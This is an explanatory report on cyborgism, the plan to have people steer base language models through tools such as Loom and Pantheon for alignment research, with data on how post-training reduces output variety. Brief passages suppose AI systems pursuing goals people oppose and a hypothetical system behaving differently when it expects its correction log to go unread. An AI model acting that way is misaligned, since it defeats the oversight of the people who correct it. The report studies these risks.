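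Base models also lack long-term coherence. They can use only a limited amount of text at once, and every token they produce becomes evidence about what kind of document they are continuing. After one wrong answer, the text looks like the work of someone who gets things wrong, so another wrong answer becomes more likely.

Language models are also poorly grounded in reality, because their only information about their present situation comes from the prompt. If the prompt doesn't give the date, the model can only guess it from general knowledge. Finally, language models aren't robust. Their output varies a lot, small errors compound, and the text can drift far from anything in the training data.

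Dupuis argues that fixing these traits, which developers treat as bugs, would supply the missing pieces of an autonomous agent. A system that keeps to a goal for weeks, understands its situation and works reliably has most of what it would need to pursue a goal that people oppose. Anyone who fixes the traits to build an alignment assistant is therefore also doing capabilities research. Dupuis also argues that the assistant is useful only for narrow tasks until these traits are fixed, and that a dangerous agent is probably close once they are. An automated alignment researcher would therefore be both very useful and safe for only a short time.

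Dupuis also expects fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of replies, to spoil what base models are good at. He argues that these methods narrow the range of what a user can get and filter everything through one character's preferences. A company with a public chatbot has to accept this to avoid scandal, but a researcher can discard an offensive or foolish continuation.

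### Oracles and genies

Dupuis objects to the research needed to build an oracle, which answers questions, or a genie, which carries out an order and then waits for the next. Such systems are an obvious compromise because they are more limited than an agent, and he leaves open whether either would be safer to use once it existed.

A genie that can run an experiment on request has to plan, keep track of its progress, understand its surroundings and avoid mistakes. An agent needs the same skills, and the genie differs from it mainly by stopping when the task is done. The case against oracles is less obvious. A base model may not answer a question at all, so a developer has to make it try. A good oracle must also split hard questions into parts, work through many steps without losing track, and have up-to-date information.

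The argument is weaker for oracles because some improvements to them add very little agency. The retrieval tools described earlier, for example, improve a model's grounding. Dupuis himself notes that a more accurate Wikipedia would be more useful without being more of an agent. Training a model to pursue a question through hundreds of steps is much closer to what worries him.

### The same traits as strengths

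Each of the four weaknesses can be useful when a person steers the model. Because a base model has no goal of its own, it will follow any line of thought, while an agent tends to pull the work back towards its own preferences. The base model's short memory allows fresh starts. A researcher who has spent a week on a failed proof can't forget it, but she can delete it from the prompt and have the model reason about the problem from scratch.

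Weak grounding lets the model take on many roles. It can continue an argument as a hostile reviewer or as a mathematician from a world where some theorem is false, and it accepts the premise completely. Dupuis notes that ChatGPT, by contrast, was reluctant to reason about unlikely hypotheticals.

High variance matters most for research. A company needs its chatbot's worst answers to be acceptable, whereas a researcher who can discard most of what she reads cares about the best ones. If each continuation has an independent chance p of containing a useful idea, the chance that at least one of n continuations contains one is

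1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, twenty independent continuations have a 64% chance of at least one success. If all twenty restate the same idea, the chance stays close to 5%. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies the same reasoning to mathematical proofs, where repeated attempts help only if they take different approaches.

The calculation leaves out the time spent reading nineteen poor continuations. It also assumes that the researcher will recognise the good one, which is often the hard part of conceptual work.

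### The person supplies the goals

Dupuis proposes to leave the simulator as it is and have a person provide what it lacks. He describes thinking as a path of many small mental steps. In an agent, preferences nudge the path at critical points, and the nudges add up. In a cyborg, the person and the model both contribute steps, but only the person's preferences nudge the path. If the model is itself an agent, its preferences also nudge the path, and they are hard to inspect inside a neural network.

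He compares prompting to rolling a ball over uneven ground. The ball obeys fixed laws, but its position gets harder to predict the further it rolls. A person steering the model therefore needs to see the text often and correct it quickly. This makes the plan depend on bandwidth, which is how much information can pass between person and model in a given time.

One half of the plan is to build tools that raise the bandwidth. The main example is Loom, the interface that shows a model's continuations as a branching tree. A user can drop a branch that has gone wrong and continue from another. Dupuis also suggests showing more of what happens inside the model. Loom could already colour each token by the probability the model had assigned it. Other displays might show how early in the network's layers its prediction of a word settled, or whether that prediction drew on distant parts of the document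 or only on the last few words. He would also like to find internal variables that change the text consistently and let the user control them, much as Carter and Nielsen's font tool had a control for boldness.

The other half is to train alignment researchers until they can roughly predict how a model will respond to a prompt. Tools help here too, because a user learns more about how the model tends to behave from seeing ten continuations side by side than from seeing a single reply.

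Dupuis looks for tasks that draw on the model's breadth of knowledge. Suppose some students are stuck on a problem, and a graduate student walks in and recognises its structure from another field. A model that has read far more than any person might make similar connections, even if it could not do the research alone. It might also translate a formal argument for someone with little mathematics, or surprise a researcher who keeps having the same thoughts. He suspects that these tasks are safer than long chains of reasoning, which seem to require more agency.

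He concedes that much of the evidence is anecdotal and that the plan might achieve little. He thinks doing present work faster has limited value, and he hopes for kinds of thinking that were not possible before, which is enhancement in the sense used here. He also warns that the person might lose control of the joint work and that the same tools could speed up capabilities research.

### Five steps towards a "neocortex prosthesis"

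In the long term, the plan is to join a language model to a person's thinking so closely that it works like an extra piece of neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception, language and planning. Dupuis says he has no background in neuroscience and calls the steps extremely speculative.

They rest on three claims about the brain. The first is that people learn most of what is in their brains during their lifetime instead of inheriting it. The second is that most of that learning consists of predicting what comes next. The third, which he calls "the most tenuous claim", is that the resulting inner model generates predictions in much the way GPT does. In support he cites predictive coding, a theory of the brain with similar ideas, and the success of predictive training in machine learning. He also cites dreams, in which the brain produces vivid scenes without outside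 input. This evidence fits the third claim but doesn't test whether brains and language models work alike in the respects that matter for joining them.

If they do, existing habits of thought suggest how to use the outer simulator. People imagine what a friend would say about their plan. They produce many ideas freely and prune them later. They picture a project that has already failed and ask what went wrong. The five steps start from these habits:

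1. People learn to use a language model as they use their own imagination, especially where the model does better.
2. Software makes this quicker. Loom, for example, supports producing and pruning ideas.
3. Developers fine-tune models on records of people working this way, perhaps with a personal model for each user.
4. People share their personal models, so that several minds are connected through them.
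5. Hardware adds signals other than text, such as brain activity recorded from the scalp or the direction of a person's gaze.

The first two steps don't require a theory of the brain, since a researcher can try an interface and see whether it helps. The third is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, because Dupuis wants to preserve the base model's range and one person's working records would be unusually narrow training data.

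### Does tuning narrow what a model produces?

The case for base models depends on the claim that further training removes variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released the base model and each later stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt with the 7-billion-parameter versions, on 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

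The Think version was trained first on worked solutions by two other models (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and finally by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Instruct went through the same stages with data from more sources. RL-Zero went through only the reinforcement learning. The changes below are given as percentages of the base model's variety.

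| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The usual training sequence removed about two thirds of the variety, as Dupuis would have expected. The wording often became more varied even as the meanings converged, so someone who reads only a few answers could easily miss the loss.

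Some of the lost variety was error. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much by removing incorrect answers on tasks where answers could be checked. After they did so, 83% of the loss remained on tasks that required following precise formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on short programming problems. The base model's variety also makes a single attempt less reliable. On school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% with one attempt, while Think solved 93%. With 16 attempts, every version got at least one right answer on 94 to 97% of the problems. A person willing to check 16 answers could therefore solve about as many problems with the base model as with one answer from Think.

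Writing stories is closer to the open-ended work that cyborgism is meant for. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 clearly different ones, against about 2.6 for the tuned versions. Yet a language model acting as judge picked the tuned versions' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. That result compares typical stories. Cyborgism depends on whether the best of a hundred base-model stories, as chosen by a careful reader, would beat the best of a hundred tuned ones, which the result leaves open.

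Part of the narrowing may come from the people who rate answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, and model the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(base model's probability of the answer)

Training on this reward, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model, raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α ÷ β. If two answers are equally useful and the base model gives one twice the probability of the other, a γ of 3 makes it eight times as probable as the other. In 6,874 pairs of replies with equal ratings for correctness, the more typical reply tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness, and the estimate of α was about 0.6.

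Training data can also have very specific effects. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories used in its tuning. It also cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation destroyed it. In Think, however, almost all of the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning. The content of the examples could explain the difference. Instruct was trained from the already narrowed Think model, and its broader data restored around 40% of the lost variety.

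Users can recover some of the variety without a base model. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a model repeatedly wrote about a woman named Elara who had left her partner. With the new request, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the death of the last star and a disc jockey's collapse. On poems, a tuned model with 70 billion parameters kept 23.8% of the base model's variety with ordinary requests and 66.8% with the new method.

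Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, those requested as a list scored 2.93, and those requested as a list with probabilities scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the probabilities added little and sometimes reduced the range of answers. Either way, more of the base model's range survives than Dupuis supposed.

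How much sameness remains depends on the measure. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors involving time, the answers formed two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the task with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images, but nobody had measured how often people use the river metaphor. They also reproduced the high average similarity between answers from the same model, about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. But 20 to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, which means much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt.

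In the same experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images. The answers became considerably more varied by the similarity measures, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could have been chance. A researcher who rewords a prompt to find new ideas can easily mistake differently worded answers for new ideas.

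### Simulators and agents in 2026

Most researchers now work with tuned assistants and agents, so it matters whether these still differ from simulators. The blog post *Janus' Simulators* describes ChatGPT as GPT playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. On this view, an assistant is still a simulator, but tuning has made one role so probable that users rarely see another. This would explain why rewording a request can bring back some of the lost variety.

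This description becomes less accurate as training moves away from prediction. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a model for right answers, whether or not anyone would be likely to write them. janus's argument that the goals belong to the characters and not to the model depends on prediction being the training objective, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model trained this way.

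Dupuis also expected loss of variety and growth of agency to go together, but in the Olmo results they did not. RL-Zero, which learned from rewards, kept 93% of the base model's variety. Think lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, where it was still learning to predict text, though from a much narrower collection. A model may therefore have learned to pursue results even if its output is varied, and may be repetitive only because it learned to predict a narrower range of text. Variety is useful to a researcher who selects among continuations, but she can infer little from it about whether the model has aims.

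Even a pure predictor may not stay passive. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* points out that a model's output can end up in its successor's training data. Suppose a model explains a formula clearly, and readers repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. The next training run then reinforces the computations that produced the explanation, because they now predict the world's text better. Over many rounds, this could favour computations that change the world in ways that make their predictions more accurate. This is a possible mechanism, and nobody has shown that it has given a model goals.

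The forecast about timing has held up only in part. Developers fixed much of what Dupuis listed, and the resulting systems are agents, as he predicted. But they became useful for empirical alignment research before any of them took control, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed in 2026. It is still unknown how long this useful period will last.

A researcher can apply part of cyborgism to these newer systems by asking for many alternatives, choosing among them and stepping in often. But she can no longer assume that only her preferences affect the text. To reduce the influence of other preferences, she has to use a base model, such as the one in the Olmo family, and accept that most of its output will be worse.

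## How does a researcher work with a model through Loom?

Most of what a base model writes isn't worth keeping, so a person working with one spends much of their time choosing among passages. Loom makes it easy to reject a passage or go back to an earlier one. janus built Loom after a few months of writing with GPT-3 and described how they use it in an appendix to *Cyborgism*.

### One session

Suppose a researcher wants to know how to distinguish an AI system that accepts correction from one that merely tolerates it. A base model may not answer a direct question, so she writes the opening of a document in which people would discuss the matter, such as the minutes of a meeting where two engineers argue about a failed test. janus similarly placed ideas inside stories, comment threads, instruction manuals and collections of quotations, and also used passages from old trees as openings.

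She then asks for several continuations, say five. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a collection of janus's writings, explains that Loom sends the prompt to the model and returns a chosen number of continuations of a chosen length. In two of the five, the engineers start talking about deadlines. Another repeats the opening, and another ends in a power cut. She picks the fifth, in which an engineer remarks that the system behaves differently when it expects nobody to read the log of corrections.

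Before continuing, the researcher edits the text. She deletes the last sentence, in which a new sensor solves everything, types "But then we would also have to", and lets the model finish the sentence. janus's own additions were usually this small, half a sentence or a single word. Often janus added nothing and steered only by choosing among the model's continuations, partly because janus often worked in styles that are hard to write by hand. Unlike a chat, the document has no fixed boundary between the person's words and the model's.

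About a paragraph later, the researcher generates completions again. janus chose each branching point deliberately and rarely let the model write for longer than that. The number of completions depended on how soon a good enough one appeared, and it averaged fewer than 5 at some times and exceeded 100 at others.

When the thread about the log stops giving her useful ideas, she returns to the earlier branch about the power cut. It now interests her more because it raises the question of what the system does when it loses contact with the people who correct it. She continues from there, and Loom keeps the first thread. The original public version of Loom let users bookmark passages, see which ones they had visited, and merge trees. The documentation for a later alpha release adds guides to pruning, filtering and search. These functions matter because the trees get large. janus's largest was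 about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch was about 300.

Each choice also affects what the model writes next. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (ukc10014, 2023), an introduction to cyborgism, describes the text built up during a session as a powerful way to guide a model, even though the model's weights don't change. A sharp observation in the minutes makes further ones more likely, in the same way that a wrong answer makes further wrong answers more likely.

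janus noticed this effect before Loom existed. In the summer of 2020 the only public way to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. For the first month or two, janus's historical scenes kept sliding into science fiction and horror. The first continuation was usually much worse than the best that GPT-3 could produce, but each new attempt took 15 seconds and the game couldn't store alternatives. janus then wrote a web program that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The writing improved so much that janus almost believed the company had switched to a stronger model. It had not.

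That comparison is informal, and janus was also gaining practice during those months. But choosing among twelve continuations instead of one should bring some improvement, and one can estimate how much.

### What a choice is worth

Ashby's measure of selection, from his example of the plumbers, applies here too. If each of N continuations was equally likely to be the one picked, the choice supplies

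control = log₂ N bits

Choosing one of 5 completions gives the researcher 2.3 bits of control over the text, and choosing one of 100 gives 6.6 bits, so reading twenty times as much gives less than three times the control.

These figures are upper limits. *Good AI Samples*, which counts the choices behind an AI-generated image in the same way, notes that predictable choices carry much less information. If four of the five continuations are gibberish, any reader would pick the fifth, so the choice doesn't reflect the researcher's own purpose. Typing can supply more information than choosing. Inserting a single word that the model had given a probability of 1 in 1,000 supplies about 10 bits, more than a choice among 100 paragraphs. This helps explain how janus could redirect a story with half a sentence.

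Bits measure how far a person determines the text, not whether it is any good. To estimate the gain in quality, suppose that the quality of continuations follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then

average gain = r × m(N) × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the continuations' quality, and m(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation r between the person's ratings and true quality is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for someone who chooses at random. The last two columns give the average gain over an unselected continuation, in standard deviations.

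| Continuations read | Bits, at most | Perfect judge | Judge with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

The weaker judge gets half the gain because they often pick a continuation they have overrated. A perfect judge who reads 5 continuations does about as well as the weaker judge who reads 60. If each continuation is 100 words long and both read 250 words a minute, the perfect judge needs two minutes per branching point and the weaker judge needs 24. Most users would gain more from learning to judge better than from generating more text.

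This is a serious limit in conceptual alignment research. A mathematician can often check whether a suggested step follows, but a researcher looking for a definition of "accepting correction" has to judge suggestions using the same understanding she hopes to improve. Her ratings may therefore be least reliable where she most needs help.

janus didn't read a fixed number of continuations, but stopped at the first one that was good enough. This is slightly more efficient. If the standard is the best 20%, a perfect judge reads 5 continuations on average and the accepted ones average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of a fixed 5. If the standard is the best 1%, the judge reads 100 on average and gets 2.67.

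Branching after every paragraph helps much more than choosing among complete texts. Suppose a text has 20 paragraphs whose quality varies independently, and a perfect judge is willing to read 100 paragraphs. The judge could generate five complete texts and keep the best. Good and bad paragraphs partly cancel out within each text, so the standard deviation of the total is √20, or about 4.5, times that of one paragraph. The gain is therefore 1.16 × 4.5, or 5.2. Choosing the best of five at every paragraph gains 1.16 twenty times, or 23.3. Real paragraphs depend on one another, though, and an argument sometimes needs a dull step before an interesting one, so a person who always picks the most striking paragraph may never reach that argument.

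The formula also shows when a base model is worth using. Suppose a tuned assistant's continuations are better on average by one of the base model's standard deviations, but vary only 40% as much. With these invented figures, a perfect judge gets better results from the base model only after reading about 14 continuations at each branching point. A judge with r = 0.5 would have to read well over 1,000, which is impractical. Whether to use a base model, which is disputed, therefore depends partly on how well the user can judge continuations.

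A program could read the continuations instead. A judge with r = 0.3 that rated 10,000 continuations would match a perfect judge who read 5, if its ratings stayed equally accurate for the very best ones. A comment on *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity* gives a reason to doubt that they would. Programs trained on many people's preferences learn an average taste, which may suit nobody when the aim is to find one sample in 10,000. Such a program might discard an unusual idea about alignment.

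### What janus got out of it

janus used GPT-3 intensively for about six months. The uses included exploring new concepts, drafting forum posts from outlines, arguing with simulated alignment researchers and generating imaginary comment sections for drafts. GPT-3 was good at describing elaborate proposals for aligning AI systems with human or AI feedback, and at naming the abstractions in them. It became a running joke that when a collaborator suggested an idea, janus would answer that GPT had suggested it days or months before.

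Even so, janus reports that GPT-3 was not "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the work is hard. It didn't help much with writing the post on simulators either. It helped indirectly, because janus learned how language models behave by spending so long with it, and the ideas in that post came from this experience. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* likewise traces the collection's articles to intuitions that janus formed over hundreds of hours with GPT-3.

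janus also lists early observations. In 2020 janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model does better at a problem if it writes out intermediate steps, and about why this works. By janus's account, the technique was not widely recognised until two years later. janus also credits long sessions with revealing the details of mode collapse (a model's tendency to fall back on the same few answers) and cases where characters in a text seemed to work out that a language model was generating them.

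One such case led to Loom. During a fight scene, a character stopped to explain how someone was weaving reality from possible futures. janus branched the story and had another character ask more, and on one branch the model produced an operating manual for a device called the Loom of Time. The manual described an interface for moving among possible continuations as if people had used it for ages. janus had not planned the manual but had already wanted an interface that displayed many continuations and saved them in a tree, so the model seems to have developed an idea that janus partly had. janus also believed that the scene could not have appeared without all the earlier choices.

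Enhancement might begin this way, but one person's account can't show how often it happens. Nobody knows what janus would have thought of in the same months without GPT-3. The running joke also has an ordinary explanation. A tree of thousands of pages contains many ideas, and a reader may notice one only after a colleague says it aloud. If so, the model had already produced the idea, but the reader had missed it when selecting text.

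Readers can also supply the meaning they find in a model's text. One person who liked the idea of language models as generators of branching worlds worried that it was attractive mainly because readers do this. A chess engine also explores an enormous tree of possibilities, but few people would find its branches profound.

The early observations are better evidence, because they concern facts about language models that other people could check. But they don't show that Loom was responsible, since janus says that others who used GPT-3 heavily also knew about chain-of-thought prompting early on. Heavy use of the model may have been enough. The testimony makes it fairly credible that a curious person can learn a lot about language models by steering one for hundreds of hours. It is much weaker evidence that this helps with alignment questions that aren't about language models.

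Others also had trouble repeating the experience. A reader who tried Loom after reading the proposal found it fun but sometimes frustrating. janus replied that the public version was old and difficult to use, and the newer versions were proprietary or not publicly accessible. Several readers discussed the psychological strain of long sessions.

janus expected the next generation of models to be considerably more useful for alignment research itself. They planned to go back to intensive use, and regretted having stopped. They had not yet tried several things they thought promising, including models trained on a user's own records, tools built into chat programs and file systems, and retrieval of past work.

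### After February 2023

Cyborgism first spread through training programmes. The 2023 editions of AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, both included work on it. *The Compleat Cybornaut* appeared that May. In it, ukc10014 acknowledged that a person who stays in charge of a base model but lacks good tools might get considerably less done than an autonomous agent, because everything has to wait for the person. Two posts called *Philosophical Cyborg* followed in June, the second subtitled *The Good Successor*.

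People outside the original group have also built Loom interfaces. OpenLoom's *Standard for Loom Interfaces* credits the concept to a February 2021 paper by Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, and defines a Loom interface as one that lets users return to any point in an exchange and explore other continuations without losing the existing ones. *Loom*, a proprietary iPhone app in development, offers the same ability as an alternative to ordinary AI chat, and its presentation features Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

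These versions branch conversations, often with tuned assistants, whereas janus branched a single text written with a base model. A user can still compare answers and abandon a bad line of questioning. But choosing between answers helps less when they are similar, and tuned assistants usually give more similar answers than base models do.

### Pantheon: the model prompts the person

The cyborgism project released its own successor to Loom in July 2024. *Pantheon Interface* describes an experimental program in which the user types thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and AI characters called daemons respond with questions or remarks meant to prompt new thoughts. The user only has to write, and the models have to work with whatever appears. Pantheon's makers contrast this with Loom, where the user has to adapt to the model. Loom users interfere as little as possible to preserve the model's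 natural behaviour, and they have to manage documents that most people find unintuitive.

A daemon consists of standing instructions and a series of prompts. When the program runs a daemon, it inserts the user's latest thought and the earlier thoughts on that branch into the prompts. The default daemons write a long list of possible responses, then use more prompts to narrow it down to one, which appears as a comment. They receive only the user's writing, not earlier comments from any daemon. The program picks a daemon at random unless the user names one. Users can write their own daemons, and can branch their own thoughts when they reach a dead end.

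The makers had wanted base models to play these characters. Their prompts produced interesting personalities, but the characters began to write nonsense as soon as a real user's notes, which looked nothing like the prompt, entered the text. The released version therefore used a tuned assistant for the daemons, GPT-4o by default. It used a base model only to guess the user's next thought, which the makers called "far from the best way to use base models".

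This failure points to a practical limit of cyborgism. A base model needs a carefully prepared document, but a researcher's working notes are fragmentary and constantly change style. Although she can shape the whole document to suit the model in Loom, a tool that fits into her normal work has to accept her notes as they are. Tuned assistants handle such notes better than base models do. The makers considered having another model rewrite the user's text to fit the base model's story, or combining base and tuned models in a single daemon, which they had tried a little.

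In Loom the person reads the rough continuations and picks one, whereas in Pantheon the model discards most of its ideas before the person sees any. This saves a lot of reading but makes the result depend on the model's judgement. One user opened the record of how some daemons had arrived at their comments and thought many of the discarded questions were better than the ones the daemons had settled on. The user wanted simple follow-up questions about particular ideas, which the daemons had ranked low because they weren't surprising.

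The makers replied that they had often noticed the same problem. They had told the daemons to favour surprising responses because the tuned model otherwise kept repeating stock replies. They had also tried a program that chose the most suitable daemon for each thought, but it kept picking the same few, so they went back to choosing at random. Both problems come from the lack of variety in tuned models, which Dupuis had given as a reason to avoid such models.

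Pantheon's makers said they had used it to brainstorm, keep a work log, and think through personal problems. They found it especially useful for getting past an empty page and keeping up a train of thought. One public comment was enthusiastic about the idea, but most of the feedback concerned error messages, lost text and the name "daemon". Nobody reported having solved a research problem with it. The makers had no particular use in mind for the program, so there was no obvious standard for testing it. They expected mostly to move on to other projects.

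### The agenda by 2026

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, the November 2023 edition of a yearly survey of the field, described the goal of cyborgism much as the original proposal had. The reviewers guessed that about six people were working on it full time, named janus and Dupuis, and listed the original proposal and some work on role play as its outputs. For comparison, they guessed that 30 people worked on OpenAI's project to build an automated alignment researcher, with computing power worth about $100 million.

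A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed Pantheon as the only output and put a question mark for the number of staff. The funding was unknown in both years, and the only criticism either review listed was the project's own. In December 2025, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* still linked to the original proposal. The reviewers spend only about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects, so they could easily miss informal work. Still, their entries suggest a small project that was publishing little.

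Dupuis has moved from helping one person think to helping groups reason better together. Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen founded Mosaic Labs, which is developing Nexus, a discussion platform meant for this purpose. Nexus draws on research into public deliberation and digital democracy. Like the original plan, it aims to connect several minds, but it doesn't depend on base models or on anyone learning to steer them.

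Others became more interested in the models themselves. This fits janus's experience, since the long sessions had taught janus more about language models than about the rest of alignment. In 2023, janus argued that people who work this closely with models make the best overseers, because they notice when a model does something unexpected. Dupuis later wrote a post called *Studying The Alien Mind*. By 2025, "model psychopathology", the study of strange model behaviour, was a recognised research area, alongside work on shaping the characters that models play.

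Most of the forum posts that link to *Cyborgism* date from 2023. Only two posts and one comment linked to it in the first four months of 2026. One post was about AI for human reasoning, and the other was a conversation with Anima Labs about the "phenomenology of digital minds", which means what it might be like, if anything, to be a digital mind. Neither post's title refers to alignment research.

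## Do the tools speed up the steps that limit alignment research?

A tool shortens a research project only if it shortens a step that the project has to wait for. In 2023, soon after the cyborgism proposal appeared, John Wentworth argued that most people who build tools for alignment researchers would miss these steps. Wentworth does conceptual alignment research and had spent about two years training others to do it. He thought weak AI could help the field much as Google search does. But almost none of the builders had worked on the hard problems, and he suspected that many had turned to tools to avoid those problems.

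The hard problems he meant are those where people can't simply see what is going wrong and try again. One is how to keep a powerful AI system from pursuing whatever people measure instead of what they want. Another is whether a system's values would survive if it modified itself. He gave no credit for tricks that work on a weak model but fail as soon as a stronger one searches for ways around them.

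Wentworth compared the builders to the founders of a company that makes software for laboratory biologists. He guessed that if no founder has worked in a laboratory, the chance of a highly useful product falls by a factor of about ten, even if they study their users carefully. If they don't, it falls by a factor of 100 or 1,000. One reader estimated that inexperience reduces the chance by 30 to 80%. This reader noted that most software that speeds up research is for general use, like spreadsheets and Google Scholar, and its makers can't have known every field it helps.

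Thibodeau, who had worked on the 2022 survey and dataset, mostly agreed with Wentworth. He had already spent six months doing his own research instead of building tools, and he thought even that was too short. He planned to keep doing both research and tool-building, so that at least one user of his tools would always know where the research got stuck.

### Four tools that miss the slow step

Wentworth gave four examples, ordered by how well the builders understood what was holding researchers back. He counted all four as failures.

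The first is a program that uses a language model to produce random ideas. Wentworth replied that the field already had plenty of random ideas. Almost all of them violate some constraint that an experienced researcher already knows. Suppose a proposal has to satisfy 20 independent constraints, and a random idea has an even chance of satisfying each. About one idea in a million (1 in 2²⁰) would satisfy them all, and reading a million 100-word ideas would take about 7,000 hours.

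Loom would greatly reduce this if each branching point settled one constraint. The researcher would read two continuations on average to find one that met each constraint, or about 40 for all 20. But she would have to know the constraints and recognise when a continuation met one, and Wentworth says the builders lack that expertise.

A reader offered a different defense of random output. People tend to keep thinking in the same direction, and changing it takes effort. A model's loosely related remarks could be random enough to change that direction but relevant enough to keep the person on the subject. The person would still do all the thinking. This use avoids the problem shown by the arithmetic above, because no single remark has to be a good proposal. But the reader had not tried it, expected no great gain in productivity, and worried that people might start to prefer ideas that merely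 sound right. Another reader wanted stranger ideas than researchers were producing, but found that ChatGPT offered only slightly wacky versions of existing ones. Wentworth agreed that ChatGPT had this limitation, which makes the first tool even less useful.

The second example is a programming environment with AI help. Wentworth called it useful and said he would try it. But coding an experiment took him hours to days, while working out which experiment was worth doing took weeks to months.

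The third tool proves theorems. Most of Wentworth's work is finding the right operationalisation, meaning a mathematical definition or measurement that captures an informal idea. A prover can show that a definition doesn't lead to the theorem he wants, but not how close the definition is to one that would.

The builders of the fourth tool have identified the slow step, and they tune a model on a collection of formal definitions so that it can suggest new ones. Wentworth imagines looking at a few examples and finding them completely ad hoc, because whoever assembled the collection didn't know what a good definition looks like. Experience matters most here, since researchers can't easily explain what is missing.

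One reader proposed paying for a better collection, and thought its editors would need to understand the philosophy of mathematics more than alignment. The same reader pointed out that finding a definition partly requires knowing what mathematics already exists. The researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, had derived from scratch results that already existed in another theory, imprecise probability. Someone else objected that infra-Bayesianism is considerably more general than imprecise probability, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment needs is already in the literature.

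A search tool can shorten this part of the slow step. Pixton (2026) gives an example from pure mathematics in *Large Language Models in Math*. He suspected that every finite connected graph (a set of points joined by lines) has a natural space of polynomials whose dimension equals the number of the graph's spanning trees. Such a space would be hard to find by keyword, but searching by meaning quickly brought him very close to what he wanted.

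### The tools Wentworth would build

While training researchers, Wentworth noticed that many of their most important skills consist of keeping track of something in their heads. A strong researcher pictures an example while working through mathematics, follows what a reader will believe at each point in a draft, or remembers which constraints matter most in a complicated problem. Students won't learn this by watching an expert work, because they can't see it happening, but experts can often explain it easily when asked.

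He would therefore start with tools that display this information. For the researcher with 20 constraints, such a tool might keep the list beside her draft and mark the constraints her latest change affects. This would free up her memory and let a colleague see how she is thinking. Thibodeau said he had the same aim. Wentworth expected his first guesses to be wrong in many ways. He advised builders to choose one person or a handful, try to make them much more productive, and correct the tool quickly.

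He thought a good tool might double the pace of research on the hard problems and, optimistically, could make it 5 to 10 times faster. These figures were for the rate-limiting steps, since making writing or coding 5 to 10 times faster is probably easier. He expected a limit because a person still has to do the important thinking. Google search is helpful, but it did not make research 100 times faster.

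To show how hard it would be to build a tool that speeds up work on the central problems 5 to 10 times, Wentworth compared it with creating a programme that reliably produces 1,000 researchers as good as the Nobel laureates of the years before the Second World War. The programme's builders would have to notice the unspoken skills that made those scientists so good, put them into words and teach them to others. He thinks the tool's builders would have to overcome most of the same difficulties.

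Another reader suggested testing claims of large gains by asking researchers whether they would rather work nine hours a day without the tool or three hours with it. Someone who says a tool has tripled their research productivity should have no preference. The reader could think of no single product that passed this test, and guessed that all mathematical software together, or Google Scholar, might have made research 1.3 to 2 times as productive.

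### Amdahl's law

Wentworth's time scales are enough for a rough calculation. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors, gives the overall speed-up S when a tool affects only part of the work:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If a tool affects work that took a share p of the original time, and makes that work s times faster, the overall speedup S can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large s gets.

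Suppose a project takes 30 days, of which a researcher spends 28 finding the right experiment and 2 coding it.

| Change | Days finding | Days coding | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Instant coding | 28 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Finding takes half as long | 14 | 2 | 1.88 |
| Both | 14 | 0 | 2.1 |
| What a fivefold gain requires | 6 | 0 | 5.0 |

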